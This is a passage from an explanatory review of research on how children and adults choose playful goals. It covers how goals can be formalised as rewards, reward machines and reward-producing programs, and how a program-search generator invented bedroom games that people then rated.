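| Searching, first experiment | 4–5 | 9 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Searching, repeat experiment | 4–5 | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Searching, repeat experiment | 3 | 17 of 29 | 22 of 29 |

Most of the four- and five-year-olds knew which side was easier to search. Before the hide-and-seek search began, the experimenter asked them which side would be easier if they really wanted to find the ball or the music. About three-quarters named the smaller side, including most of those who had just chosen to play on the larger one.

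They also did not act at random. All 13 children who went for a pencil on the wall during play reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who took a roundabout route to the stickers followed the spiral. Some added their own rules. One child walked the spiral backwards, and another went round it five times, at one point putting the stickers back before starting again. Chu and Schulz call this behaviour *conditionally rational*, meaning efficient given the costs and rewards the child has chosen.

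An observer who reasoned only as Liu and colleagues propose would conclude that the child who went round five times valued the stickers very highly. Children seem able to explain such behaviour as play instead. Chu and Schulz showed 24 children, aged three to six, three stories in which one character did a job efficiently and another did it inefficiently, for example by hopping in a circle on the way to a box. When asked who was playing, 14 children chose the inefficient character in all three stories and nine did so in two. But the question told them that one character was playing, and the inefficient actions were more noticeable, so this is weaker evidence than the children's own behaviour.

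The fetching experiment is the most convincing because half the children played first and half helped first. Even on the first task alone, 14 of 19 children chose the option that took more effort when playing, but only 2 of 19 did when helping. The effect was much clearer for the stickers than for the pencils, where 7 of 19 children reached for the wall even when helping. In the search experiments, play always came second, so some children may have wanted a harder search after an easy one.

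Three-year-olds mostly chose the larger search in both conditions. Only 12 of the 29 could say which side was easier, so they may not have understood the difference in effort. Chu and Schulz also suggest that three-year-olds may value play more than older children do, and treat even a practical request as a chance to play. These results therefore don't establish when children start to take on needless effort.

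The children also didn't invent these goals from scratch. The experimenter told them what to get or find, and the spiral and the wall gave them obvious ways to make the task harder. The children added a restriction on how to do it. Such restrictions are an important part of many games, including those that adults invented for Davidson and colleagues' simulated bedroom.

### The case for pointless goals

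Psychologists have several explanations for why people and other animals play. Play can build physical skills, strengthen friendships or advertise fitness. It may also be a by-product of useful behaviour, as when dolphins that blow bubbles to trap fish also blow them when there are no fish around. *In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) offers a different explanation for the strange variety of human goals, arguing that a goal can be valuable for the thinking it makes possible, even if it is foolish or unachievable.

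The argument starts with someone who wants any new idea, and so has infinitely many possibilities to consider and no way to tell which are promising. A goal narrows the possibilities because it contains information about what a solution must be like. If a child decides to cross the dining room without touching the floor, the chairs become stepping stones, a cushion might bridge a gap, and any plan that involves walking on the carpet is ruled out. The child can test each plan against the goal without knowing whether crossing the room this way is worth doing.

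Chu and colleagues claim that this can lead people to ideas beyond what they already know or have observed. Others can then use these ideas for their own purposes and adapt them over generations, so a pointless goal can contribute to a culture long after everyone has forgotten it.

Chu and Schulz add a reason for children to pursue goals that aren't useful. If children explored only where they expected to learn something, they would miss whatever they had no reason to expect. Taking on an arbitrary difficulty forces them to try new ways of exploring. On this view, the reward of play comes from thinking. A rival view is that it comes from learning progress, the rate at which performance on a goal is changing.

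Chu (2023), in *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism*, found that children and adults endorse speculative ideas, even implausible ones, because they judge a new proposal mainly by how well it answers the question. This fits the claim that people use goals to evaluate ideas when they lack evidence, but it doesn't show that the ideas are good. The play experiments don't show this either, because they measured whether children put in extra effort, not whether they thought of anything new as a result. Chu and Schulz call their account of the function of play speculative.

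A direct test would give some people an arbitrary goal, others a useful one and others no goal, with the same materials and the same amount of time. It would count against the argument if those with the arbitrary goal produced no more new and workable plans than the rest, or if their plans rarely helped with later problems, since the proposed benefit depends on reusing them. The argument would also be largely unnecessary if children's choice of arbitrary goals closely followed how much they were learning, because learning alone would then explain the choice.

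Children might also enjoy these goals simply because they chose them. When researchers ask what makes an activity playful, children often mention choice and autonomy. An experimenter could separate this from the pleasure of changing effort and rewards by assigning the same odd restriction to some children and letting others choose it. Chu and Schulz suggest another test, which changes only the reward. They predict that children would run faster down a hallway to win 30 meaningless points than to fetch a part that a toy needs. If children consistently ran faster for the part, that would count against the idea that they enjoy arbitrary rewards as well as extra effort.

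### Choosing and keeping a goal at four

Leclercq, Gimenes and colleagues (2023), in *Goal choice in preschoolers is influenced by context, cognitive flexibility, and metacognition*, studied how children choose among options they are given. They tested 100 children in northern France, with an average age of four years and four months, and tested them again about six months later. The children had up to 12 minutes to do a 24-piece jigsaw. Before starting, each child looked at three illustrated boards and chose whether to do the edges first, do one character at a time, or place pieces at random.

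The researchers call this choice a learning goal because four-year-olds are still learning to do jigsaws. In the terms used so far, it is closer to a choice of means, since the end is always a finished puzzle.

On one day, the researchers warned the children that something would change. On a later day, they made a change without warning after the child had placed four pieces. They either turned the puzzle upside down or took away a sheet showing where the pieces went, and then asked the child to choose a board again. In the first round of testing, 64 children switched boards after the announced change and 49 after the unannounced one. The difference was statistically significant, but Leclercq and colleagues had expected more switching after the unannounced change. They suggest that the warning prompted children to rethink their plan or distracted them. Six months later the difference had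 gone, with 50 and 49 children switching.

The study has no baseline for these numbers. A child who picked one of three boards at random each time would switch two times in three, so 64 switches in 100 could mean that many children had no settled choice to abandon. Children chose only once in the condition without a change, so we can't tell how many would have switched anyway. The announced change also always came on an earlier day than the unannounced one, and children may have become more consistent with practice.

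Leclercq and colleagues also used two measures each of cognitive flexibility, the ability to adapt one's thinking when circumstances change, and metacognition, the knowledge and control of one's own thinking. Flexibility scores on a card-sorting test predicted switching in the second round (p = 0.02), while scores on a test of switching attention fell just short of significance in the first (p = 0.057). Teachers' ratings of metacognitive skill predicted switching in the first round (p = 0.045), and an interview about how the child had done the jigsaw predicted it in the second (p = 0.02). All of these effects appeared only after the unannounced change, when children with better metacognition were more likely to keep their original choice.

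The researchers take this as support for their hypotheses, but they ran 16 such tests, and no measure predicted switching in both rounds. One p-value below 0.05 would be unsurprising by chance in that many tests, and none of the three results would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The researchers also did not check whether children used the method they had chosen.

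In Chu's dissertation, by contrast, children aged four to six, like adults, stuck with a goal they had chosen even when an easier alternative was available. The two findings are compatible if children readily change how they pursue a goal but stay attached to the goal itself. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that such attachment can look irrational but saves mental effort, protects the goal from interference and keeps people motivated when there is no immediate reward. A child halfway round the spiral has to keep following it for the game to continue, even though the child could walk straight to the box and get the stickers at any moment.

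## How can a goal be written down precisely?

A child who follows the spiral to the stickers is keeping to a rule about how to reach them. Someone who saw the child only at the end, holding the stickers, could not tell whether the child had kept to it. A precisely written goal lets people settle such cases from a *trace*, the recorded sequence of states and actions from one stretch of behaviour. Everyone who applies the goal to the same trace gets the same verdict or score.

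Researchers can write a goal as a target state, a reward for each step, a reward machine or a program. To compare these formats, take a player who stands on a rug, throws a ball at a bin and wants as many hits as possible. Here is a trace of three throws:

| Moment | Player on the rug | Player holds the ball | Ball moving | Ball in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
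| 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 6 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 7 | no | yes | no | no |
| 8 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 9 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 10 | yes | no | no | no |

Only the first throw is a fair hit, so the right count is one. On the second, the player throws from beside the rug and steps onto it while the ball is in the air. On the third, the ball drops into the bin and bounces out.

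### A target, a reward and a small machine

A target state for this game could be "the ball is at rest in the bin". The trace reaches it at moment 3 and again at moment 6. A target state is enough if only the result matters, but it does not count hits or rule out a throw from the wrong place.

Adding up the rewards from each step can count events. If the reward is 1 whenever a moving ball comes to rest in the bin, the total for this trace is 2, which is one too many. Moments 2 and 3 are identical to moments 5 and 6 in every column, so a rule based only on the current step must give both landings the same reward. Computer scientists call such a reward *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state.

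Recording where each throw began is simpler than giving the reward when the ball leaves the hand. At that moment the table still shows where the player is standing, but nobody knows whether the ball will go in. The designer would have to know each throw's chance of success to make the reward match the hit count even on average.

A reward machine keeps this record. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a kind of finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of internal states and moves between them as events occur. Three states are enough for this game:

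- **Waiting.** The machine moves to *ready* when the player is on the rug with the ball in hand.
- **Ready.** It moves to *flying* when the ball leaves the player's hand and is moving. If the player steps off the rug with the ball, it goes back to *waiting*.
- **Flying.** When the ball stops, the machine pays 1 if the ball is in the bin and 0 if it isn't, then goes back to *waiting*.

On the trace above, the machine is in *ready* at moment 1 and *flying* at moment 2, and it gives a reward of 1 at moment 3. It stays in *waiting* throughout the second throw because the player was off the rug when last holding the ball. It is in *ready* again at moment 8 and *flying* at moment 9, but gives no reward at moment 10. The total reward is 1, which is correct.

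Reward machines can express sequences, loops and conditions. Toro Icarte and Klassen designed them to show a learning agent how its reward works, whereas most methods give the agent only the reward values. In their experiments, agents that used this information needed less experience and learned better policies.

But the fixed number of states is a limitation. If only the first hit with each ball counts, a single machine has to track which balls have already scored, so with ten balls it needs at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Some rules can't be expressed by any reward machine. For example, if a game of unlimited length ends once misses outnumber hits, the machine would have to track how far hits are ahead of misses, and that lead could grow to any size.

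### What no reward for each step can express

Choosing a better reward may not fix the trouble with the second throw. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) fixed the environment, including what counts as a state, and asked whether a Markov reward could always capture what a designer wants. They proved that in some cases no Markov reward can.

In the simplest version of the question Abel and colleagues studied, the designer sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function expresses this task if every acceptable policy earns the highest possible total reward from the starting state and every other policy earns less. They proved that some tasks have no such reward function, and that the same is true for some tasks in which the designer ranks policies or traces.

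One of their examples is an agent on a grid that may move in any direction but must always move in the same one. Another has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. In a bedroom version of the second example, a player throws once at the bin and then once at a shelf, and must throw one ball overarm and the other underarm. A Markov reward would give *a* for an overarm throw at the bin, *b* for an underarm throw at the bin, *c* for an overarm throw at the shelf and *d* for an underarm throw at the shelf.

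| Throw at the bin | Throw at the shelf | Allowed? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overarm | Underarm | yes | a + d |
| Underarm | Overarm | yes | b + c |
| Overarm | Overarm | no | a + c |
| Underarm | Underarm | no | b + d |

The two allowed totals add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the two forbidden ones. The designer therefore can't pick numbers that make both allowed totals higher than both forbidden ones. Discounting the second throw doesn't help, because it only rescales *c* and *d*.

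To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets, and could express fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets may not resemble anything a person would want, though, so we can't infer from these results how often Markov rewards fail to express real goals.

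*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that these proofs rely on counterexamples and do not give general conditions under which a Markov reward works. According to Abel and Ho, Bowling and colleagues found exact conditions for a broader setting in 2023. These conditions require a person's preferences to satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth axiom about timing.

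Abel and colleagues also provide a fast method that finds a suitable reward function for any one finite environment, or reports that there is none. But some tasks need a different reward function in each environment, even though the states and actions are the same. This matters for people's goals because a child can apply the rule about overarm and underarm throws in another room without working out new numbers.

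The theorem applies only to a fixed description of the state. If the state also records how the player threw the first ball, a Markov reward can easily express the rule. A designer can make many goals expressible this way, but the agent then has a larger state to learn about. Designers therefore need a way to write down the extra memory that a goal requires, and a program does this compactly.

### Goals as reward-producing programs

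Davidson and colleagues propose that human goals can be represented as *reward-producing programs*, code that reads a trace and returns a score. The idea goes back to a 2022 paper by Davidson, Gureckis and Lake, *Creativity, Compositionality, and Common Sense in Human Goal Generation*, which modelled games as programs that map the states a player visits to a score.

The researchers write these programs in a domain-specific language, a small programming language built for one purpose. They started from the Planning Domain Definition Language, a notation for planning problems, and changed it when people's games did not fit. A program has up to four parts:

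- **Setup** (optional) describes how to arrange the room before play. It separates conditions that must last throughout the game, such as the bin staying on the bed, from those that can change, such as the balls starting on the desk.
- **Preferences** describe the events that matter in the game. Despite the name, a preference here is a pattern to look for in the trace.
- **Terminal conditions** (optional) say when the game ends. Without them, the player decides when to stop.
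- **Scoring** turns the number of times each pattern occurred into a final score.

Most preferences use two operators. *Once* requires a condition to be true at a single moment, and *hold* requires it to be true at every moment until the next condition applies. The moments must follow one another without gaps.

The game below is built around throwInBin, a preference from a participant's game, reworded here in plainer terms. The other lines are simplified examples of what the language can do.

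```
SETUP
  the bin is on the bed and stays there

PREFERENCE throwInBin, for some ball b
  once:  the player is on the rug and holds b
  hold:  b is moving and the player does not hold it
  once:  b is not moving and is in the bin

PREFERENCE throwAttempt, for some ball b
  once:  the player holds b
  hold:  b is moving and the player does not hold it
  once:  b is not moving

END when count(throwAttempt) >= 3

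SCORE = 5 × count(throwInBin) − count(throwAttempt)
```

The program can be run by hand on the trace, assuming that the bin stays on the bed:

1. Moments 1 to 3 match throwInBin. The player holds the ball on the rug, the ball flies, and it comes to rest in the bin. They also match throwAttempt.
2. Moments 4 to 6 match only throwAttempt. At moment 4, the last one before the ball leaves the player's hand, the player is off the rug.
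3. Moments 8 to 10 also match only throwAttempt, because the ball ends up outside the bin. It doesn't matter that the player was off the rug at moment 7, since the pattern starts at the last moment before the throw.
4. There have now been three attempts, so the game ends. The score is 5 × 1 − 3 = 2.

Davidson and colleagues translate *once* and *hold* into linear temporal logic, an established notation for statements about what happens next, what is always true, or what stays true until something else happens. Most of what a program adds is in its other parts, which let it refer to "some ball" without naming one, do arithmetic on counts, and count in several ways. A programmer can reward only the first hit with each ball, however many balls there are, by changing *count* to *count-once-per-objects*. The rule that ends the game when misses outnumber hits takes one line.

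Programs and reward machines can also be used together. Davidson and colleagues score a trace with an interpreter that turns a program into a longer state machine, which then tracks progress through the trace.

A program can be exact and still fail to capture the point of the game. The language has no separate condition for throwing, so a ball counts as thrown if it is moving and nobody is holding it, which is also true of a rolled or dropped ball. If the bin is within reach of the rug, a player can lean over, drop the ball in and score a hit. Another preference from a participant's game, which the researchers labelled ballDroppedInBin, differs from throwInBin only in where the player starts. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes the same risk for robots, where precise code can reward the wrong behaviour if the available variables leave out something important about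 the task.

### The games people invented

Davidson and colleagues filled their simulated bedroom with balls, blocks, furniture and other everyday objects. They contacted 192 people through Prolific, a recruitment website, and 114 finished the experiment. Participants explored one of three versions of the room, which had different numbers of toys, and then invented a one-player game. The game had to have a scoring system and use only what was in the room. Participants described it in ordinary English, estimated how many points they would score, and could then play and revise it.

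The researchers excluded 8 games that broke these rules, 6 duplicates, 6 that were unclear and 2 that were too complex to model. They kept 98 games and translated each into a program by hand. (The published exclusions do not quite add up to this total, even allowing for 12 people whom the researchers paid after technical problems.)

They then counted how often people's games used the same building blocks. A *structure* here is one *once* or *hold* line, or a similar condition, with the names of the objects removed, so "once the player holds a block" and "once the player holds a ball" are the same structure. The games contained 126 different structures. The most common, the *hold* line in throwInBin, occurred 62 times. The five most common made up 47.5 per cent of all occurrences, and three of these five are enough to write a simple game of throwing a ball into a bin. Half of the structures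 (63) appeared only once.

Davidson and colleagues see the common structures as evidence that people build goals by recombining familiar parts, and the rare ones as evidence of creativity. For example, two structures appeared only in one participant's game, which was to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

The evidence for reuse is fairly strong, although giving everyone balls and a bin probably encouraged it. The evidence for novelty is weaker than "half of all structures" suggests, because the 63 rare structures account for only about 12 per cent of occurrences. Many items in a small collection also normally appear just once. About half of the different words in an ordinary text often appear only once, and that alone doesn't show that the writer is inventive. The unusual games themselves are better evidence of novelty,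 particularly since the researchers had not asked anyone to be original.

The games also reflect common sense about how objects behave. Participants threw balls and stacked blocks. A few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls or proposed throwing the chair or the laptop. One participant specified that a beach ball should land *on* the bin because it was too big to fit inside. The language allows impossible goals, such as one that requires a bin to be inside a ball, so the common sense must have come from the participants. The data don't show whether they were reasoning about physics, remembering games they already knew or learning from their time in the simulated room.

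Davidson and colleagues also used the programs to train a generator of new games.

### How much do the programs leave out?

The most serious difficulty is that the researchers translated the games themselves and extended the language to fit the games as they went, so it is not surprising that the finished language could express the 98 games. A tougher test would be to have other people translate new games without changing the language. If two people translated the same game separately and their programs gave different scores to the same trace, some of the apparent structure would come from the translator.

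Davidson and colleagues accept that some meaning was probably lost in translation and that some of their choices may have been arbitrary. They checked the programs against recordings of participants in the room. Of the 249 setup conditions and preferences in the 98 programs, 226 were each satisfied by at least one participant's actions. The researchers judged another 11 to be very difficult but possible, and their interpreter could not check the other 12. Of the 98 participants, 86 satisfied at least one part of their own program, and 56 satisfied every part.

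This shows that the programs describe things people can do. It is weaker evidence that each program captures what its author meant. The 42 participants who did not satisfy their whole program may have missed their throws or not bothered to play, since they weren't paid to, but some translations may also be wrong. Many people given a ball and a bin will throw the ball into the bin, so a participant could satisfy a simple program by accident. It would help to know how often participants satisfied programs written for other people's games. The researchers could also have asked participants to score some traces themselves and compared those scores with the programs' scores.

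Davidson and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of the translation. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026), language models turn goals for physics puzzles, such as making a red ball hit a green object, into programs that return a pass or fail result and a score between 0 and 1 for partial success. This removes some of the manual work, but someone still has to check that the program matches what the person meant. The puzzle goals are also much simpler than many of the bedroom games.

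Davidson and colleagues asked for games with a scoring system and left out those that required too much subjective judgement or interpretation. The 98 games that remained were therefore unusually suitable for programs. "Throw the ball as gracefully as you can" is a good goal for a child, but a person would have to judge the throw. Few games were unclear, so leaving them out probably did not change the structure counts much. But we can't infer from these games what proportion of people's goals a program could capture.

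Some everyday goals are vague, and better instructions would not make them precise. Davidson and colleagues say that wanting to do well in school, for example, has no obvious program. They suggest representing such a goal as a probability distribution over many programs, or as a program with random elements. One program might score average marks, and another might score improvement since last year. This would capture a student's uncertainty about what doing well means, but it would not explain how the student came to consider those programs, or why the student might get excellent marks and then decide that marks were never the goal.

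Games are also only one kind of goal. Davidson and colleagues expect their approach to extend to games for several players, such as tag, and to practical goals, such as finding the light switch in an unfamiliar flat without bumping into anything, though each new area would need changes to the language. A follow-up, *Goal inference using reward-producing programs in a novel physics environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025), applies the idea to goals that people created in a physics game, but these are still playful goals with clear scores.

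They also argue that requiring a scoring system was not very restrictive, because any goal can be scored by rewarding its achievement. This is true, but it does little to make a vague goal precise. A program that gives a reward of 1 for "doing well in school" still needs a definition of doing well.

Like a telic state, a program represents at most what a goal is about. It leaves out commitment to the goal, since participants could propose a game without caring about the score.

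### Describing a goal and storing it

All this evidence concerns whether a program can describe a goal, not whether people's minds store goals as programs. A program could describe a person's goal without being stored in their mind, just as an equation can describe a thrown ball's path without being stored in the ball.

Davidson and colleagues are making a proposal about the mind, and they refer to a "mental language of goal programs". Their language draws on language-of-thought theories, which hold that people think in an inner symbolic code. They hope the proposal will be useful, but do not claim that it explains every variation in people's goals.

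Abel and Ho distinguish the form of a goal from its meaning. On their account, two goals have the same meaning if they rank ways of behaving in the same order, even if they are written differently. Eating out less and cooking at home more have nearly the same meaning, but the second is a better starting point for planning because it is easier to think of a dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. In the bedroom, throwInBin and the three-state machine count the same hits, so nobody could tell by watching a player throw whether either resembles what is in the player's head.

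The main argument that the mind represents goals as programs is that people can easily recombine and adapt goals. A child who knows the bin game can play it from the desk, with a different ball or with double points for a bounce off the wall. Each variation changes only one part of the program. But Abel and Ho describe work by Tasse and colleagues showing that, under certain assumptions, ordinary reward functions can also be combined using *and*, *or* and *not*.

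*Causality in the human niche* (2025) cites a study by Velez-Ginorio and colleagues in which a model that expressed goals as compositional programs captured much of how people infer each other's goals from their actions. This suggests that people treat other people's goals as having parts, but it does not rule out another format with the same parts.

To learn about the format, researchers need to measure something that depends on it, such as how long a goal takes to learn, how well people remember it or what mistakes they make. If people store goals as programs, a game with a longer program should be harder to remember than one with a shorter program, even when both are equally hard to play and take equally long to explain in English. People should also tend to drop or swap whole parts of a goal, for example by forgetting the rug but remembering the bin. Molinaro and Collins found that people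 learned better with one-feature goals, which fits the prediction about program length, but most theories of memory would also predict that a simple rule is easier.

Any such test depends on the language chosen, because a goal that takes one line in one language may take ten in another. Researchers would have to fix the language before collecting data, because otherwise they could adjust it afterwards until the difficult goals had the long programs.

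## Can a computer generate goals that people take for human ones?

If a goal can be written as a program, a computer can in principle invent goals by writing new programs. But the language for the bedroom games allows impossible goals, and random code is far more likely to produce nonsense than a game anyone would play. Davidson and colleagues built the Goal Program Generator to find the rare good games.

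The generator combines a fitness function, which scores how closely a program resembles the games people invented, with a search for high-scoring programs of many different kinds. It is not a language model. It learned from the 98 games and from recordings of participants playing in the simulated room.

### Scoring a game

The generator first computes 89 features of a program, each a number between 0 and 1. (An appendix to the 2024 preprint by Davidson and colleagues gives 50 for the final version.) Some features describe the program's size and depth. Others flag mistakes, such as a ball that is declared but never used, or scoring rules that can't produce a positive score. Five features measure how typical the program's sequences of code are of the human games. Two more approximate common sense by measuring the proportion of the program's conditions that at least one participant had satisfied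 in the room. A ball on the desk scores higher on this measure than a bed on the desk.

The fitness of a game *g* is a weighted sum of its features:

f(g) = θ₁φ₁(g) + θ₂φ₂(g) + … + θ₈₉φ₈₉(g)

Here φ₁(g) is the value of the first feature and θ₁ is its weight. Learning the weights requires bad games to compare with the good ones. The researchers made these by deleting a random part of a human game and replacing it with one generated at random from the rules of the language. A damaged copy of throwInBin might end with the desk resting on the ball. They made 1,024 damaged copies of each game, or 100,352 in all.

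Training then reduces this quantity, called the loss:

L = −log [ exp f(g⁺) / ( exp f(g⁺) + Σ exp f(g⁻) ) ]

where g⁺ is a human game and the sum runs over a set of damaged ones, g⁻. If the human game scores 3 and two damaged games score 1 and 0, the loss is about 0.17. If the first damaged game also scored 3, the loss would be about 0.72. The damaged games that look most like real ones therefore have the most influence on the weights.

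The researchers also adjusted the features by hand. They looked at the highest-scoring damaged games, added features to catch the flaws they saw, and dropped features that made little difference. In the final version, the two largest weights go to features that compare a program's code with the code of the human games, and the third largest goes to one of the common-sense features. Fitness therefore mainly measures resemblance to 98 particular games, so a game worth playing can still score badly.

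### One round of the search

The fittest human games are mostly simple ball-throwing games, so a search for fitness alone would probably return many versions of the same game. Davidson and colleagues avoided this with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. It divides possible solutions into niches and keeps the best one it finds in each. A mediocre stacking game is kept if it is the best in its niche, because it doesn't compete with throwing games.

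A game's niche depends on whether it has a setup, how many preferences it has (up to four), and which of nine example preferences those preferences resemble, if any. That gives 2,000 niches, 1,430 of them for games with four preferences. The search starts with 1,024 random programs rather than human games, and puts up to 128 of them in the archive.

Suppose that the archive already contains a game whose only preference is throwInBin. A round of the search could go like this:

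1. **Pick a parent.** The search picks a program from the archive at random, and this time it is the throwInBin game.
2. **Change it.** The search chooses a type of change at random. It might regrow part of the program, insert or delete a line, or recombine the program with another one. Say it picks recombination, and the other game is to throw a ball from beside the desk onto the bed. The two programs swap their last lines. In one of the two offspring, the player now stands on the rug and has to land the ball on the bed.
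3. **Check it.** The offspring must pass 21 tests of basic coherence. It would fail if it still declared a bin that it no longer used. Programs that fail go into a second archive, where they can still become parents, but the researchers don't count them as results.
4. **Find its niche.** The new preference resembles the example of throwing a ball onto the bed, so the offspring belongs in a different niche from its parent.
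5. **Keep it or discard it.** If the niche is empty, the offspring moves in. Otherwise it has to be fitter than the current occupant. With a fitness of 36.9 against 36.4, it would take over.

The search repeated this 6,144,000 times. It filled half of the niches in about the first 5 per cent of the search, and 95 per cent of them in about the first 10 per cent.

The generator doesn't search for goals as people do, since nobody invents a game by trying out six million others. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores the limits on people's resources, and that these limits may make short goals easier to think of and remember. They propose that people judge possible goals by a standard they have learned, but they are much less committed to the idea that people search as the generator does.

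### What the generator produced

The search filled all 2,000 niches. Of the 2,000 programs, 1,889 (94.45 per cent) were fitter than the least fit human game, and exactly half were fitter than the median human game. These figures show that the search worked, but they are little evidence of whether the games are good, because the search was designed to increase fitness.

Some of the games seem like ones a person could invent. In one, the player has 30 seconds to throw dodgeballs onto the top shelf and gets a point for each one that stays there. Others have odd details. A block-stacking game multiplies the number of stacks by 1.4 for no obvious reason. Another gives 40 points for each dodgeball in the bin, multiplied by the number of credit cards or CDs in the bin. In a third, the player has to throw golf balls into the bin and stack blocks, but loses four points for every golf ball that lands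 in the bin.

To see which parts of the generator mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time (ablation). They counted the generated games in which every part had been satisfied at some point in participants' recorded play. The full generator produced 1,515 such games out of 2,000. Removing the two common-sense features reduced this to 584.

Without the features that measure coherence, it was 1,224. These features detect programs whose parts are unrelated, such as a game that ends after five throws but gives points only for putting blocks on the desk.

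Both results suggest that the features help, but the comparison favours the common-sense features because they use the same recordings as the test. The recordings are also incomplete. A game can be playable even if no participant did what it requires.

Recombination also mattered, as fitness fell sharply when the researchers removed the operation that swaps parts between programs. When they removed only some more specialised changes they had designed, average fitness rose slightly, but fewer of the recordings satisfied any part of the games. Davidson and colleagues accept that this is a limited test of whether people build goals from familiar parts. Even without swapping, the generator writes in a language made of reusable parts. Each participant also invented only one game, so we can't tell from the data whether a person reuses parts from one game to the next.

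The search was essential. More than six million programs drawn at random from the language filled only 251 niches, and only 11 programs passed the coherence tests.

The ablations show what this generator needs to produce fit or feasible programs. They are weaker evidence about people, who might make sensible games in some other way.

### How people rated the games

The researchers asked 100 new participants to rate games without telling them where the games came from. Thirty were human games, and 30 were *matched* games, which the generator had produced for the same niches as the human ones. The other 30 were *unmatched* games, which the generator had produced for niches that no human game filled. Each participant rated three games of each kind on seven scales from 1 to 5. After exclusions, 892 evaluations remained.

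| Average rating | Human | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Fun to watch | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.02 |
| Helpful for learning to use the room | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.84 |
| Difficult (3 is about right) | 2.58 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

The human and matched games did not differ significantly on any scale. In the main analysis, which allowed for differences between raters and between individual games, the unmatched games scored significantly lower than the other two kinds on how understandable, fun to play, fun to watch and human-like they were.

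The matched games differed from the human ones, mostly in their details. Davidson and colleagues compared each matched game with the human game from its niche by checking which recordings satisfied some part of each. The two games shared more than half of these recordings in only 7 of the 30 pairs. Still, each matched game had the same number of preferences as its human partner, and they were of similar types.

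### Were the matched games indistinguishable?

Davidson and colleagues say in their abstract that raters found the matched games "indistinguishable" from human ones, and the version that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025 keeps this word. The word is too strong for the evidence, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

On the underlying scale of the statistical analysis, human games were 0.20 more human-like than matched games (standard error 0.27, 95 per cent confidence interval about −0.34 to 0.74). The gap between human and unmatched games was 1.40, so the true gap between human and matched games could be about half that size. The researchers didn't report a test of whether the two kinds are equivalent, which would require them to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter and then show that the whole interval falls within that limit.

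The raters also disagreed a lot. The usual measure of agreement is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.15 for how human-like the games were, and ranged from 0.02 to 0.23 across the seven scales. This disagreement makes small differences harder to detect, though the study still found larger ones for the unmatched games.

On average, raters found fitter games more human-like. When Davidson and colleagues adjusted for fitness, the gap between human and matched games tripled to 0.61, just short of significance (p = 0.056). If the gap is real, people notice something in human games that the 89 features don't capture.

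Raters scored how human-like each game seemed and never had to say whether a person had invented it, so "indistinguishable" also misleadingly suggests that they tried to tell the games apart. Even the games people invented averaged only 2.81, where 3 means "moderately human-like".

One reason may be that raters didn't see the human games in their creators' own words. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 helped turn every program, including the human ones, back into English. This kept raters from spotting the human games by their style, which was fair to the generator, but it may also have made those games seem less human. Two of the human games that did worst relative to their fitness involved building with blocks, and the researchers suspect there were more natural ways to describe them.

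Higher fitness also predicted lower ratings for creativity, and raters found fitter games easier and less helpful for learning to use the room. Davidson and colleagues think the fitness function gives its highest scores to the most typical games in the dataset, which are simple throwing games. If so, a better search would produce more ordinary games, and raters might well find them more human-like for that reason. But the researchers also wanted to explain the variety of people's games, including the ideas that only one participant had.

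The 2025 version adds some limitations. The researchers found signs that the fitness function may fit their small dataset too closely. They also note that the function applies one standard to everybody, although people may want different things from a game.

### Why the empty niches matter

The unmatched games are the better test of whether the generator can come up with something new. The human games fill only 47 of the 2,000 niches. The generator had no human examples to learn from in the other 1,953, so it had to combine what it had learned in new ways. Raters found these unmatched games harder to understand, less fun and less human-like. They didn't find them more creative, even though no participant had invented a game of the same type.

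The real gap may be larger than the gap in ratings. People rated 40 unmatched games, but the researchers left out the ten with the lowest fitness because they scored so far below the other games. This was a reasonable way to keep differences in fitness from distorting the comparison, but it probably also made the unmatched games look better. The remaining 30 come from about 1.5 per cent of the empty niches, and the researchers say it is hard to know how representative they are.

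Among the unmatched games alone, fitter ones were still more understandable, more fun to play and more human-like, and the link with lower creativity was no longer significant. The problem seems to be that parts that make sense separately don't always make sense together as a game. A person would probably notice that it makes no sense to throw golf balls into a bin if every hit loses points. The generator has a feature that flags preferences with no objects in common, as in this game, where one part uses golf balls and a bin and the other uses only blocks. But fitness adds up all the features, so a game can have this flaw and still score well.

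The 98 games from people could fill at most 98 niches, so many of the empty niches may contain good games that nobody in the sample thought of. Others may be empty because people don't like games of that kind, and a low rating there might not reflect a flaw in the generator. Researchers could separate these explanations by collecting more games from people until some fall in niches that used to be empty, then comparing each one with the generator's game for the same niche. If people's games were rated much higher, the generator would be missing something about how people invent games. If both were rated poorly, the more likely explanation would be that people don't like that kind of game.

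### Language models as inventors and judges

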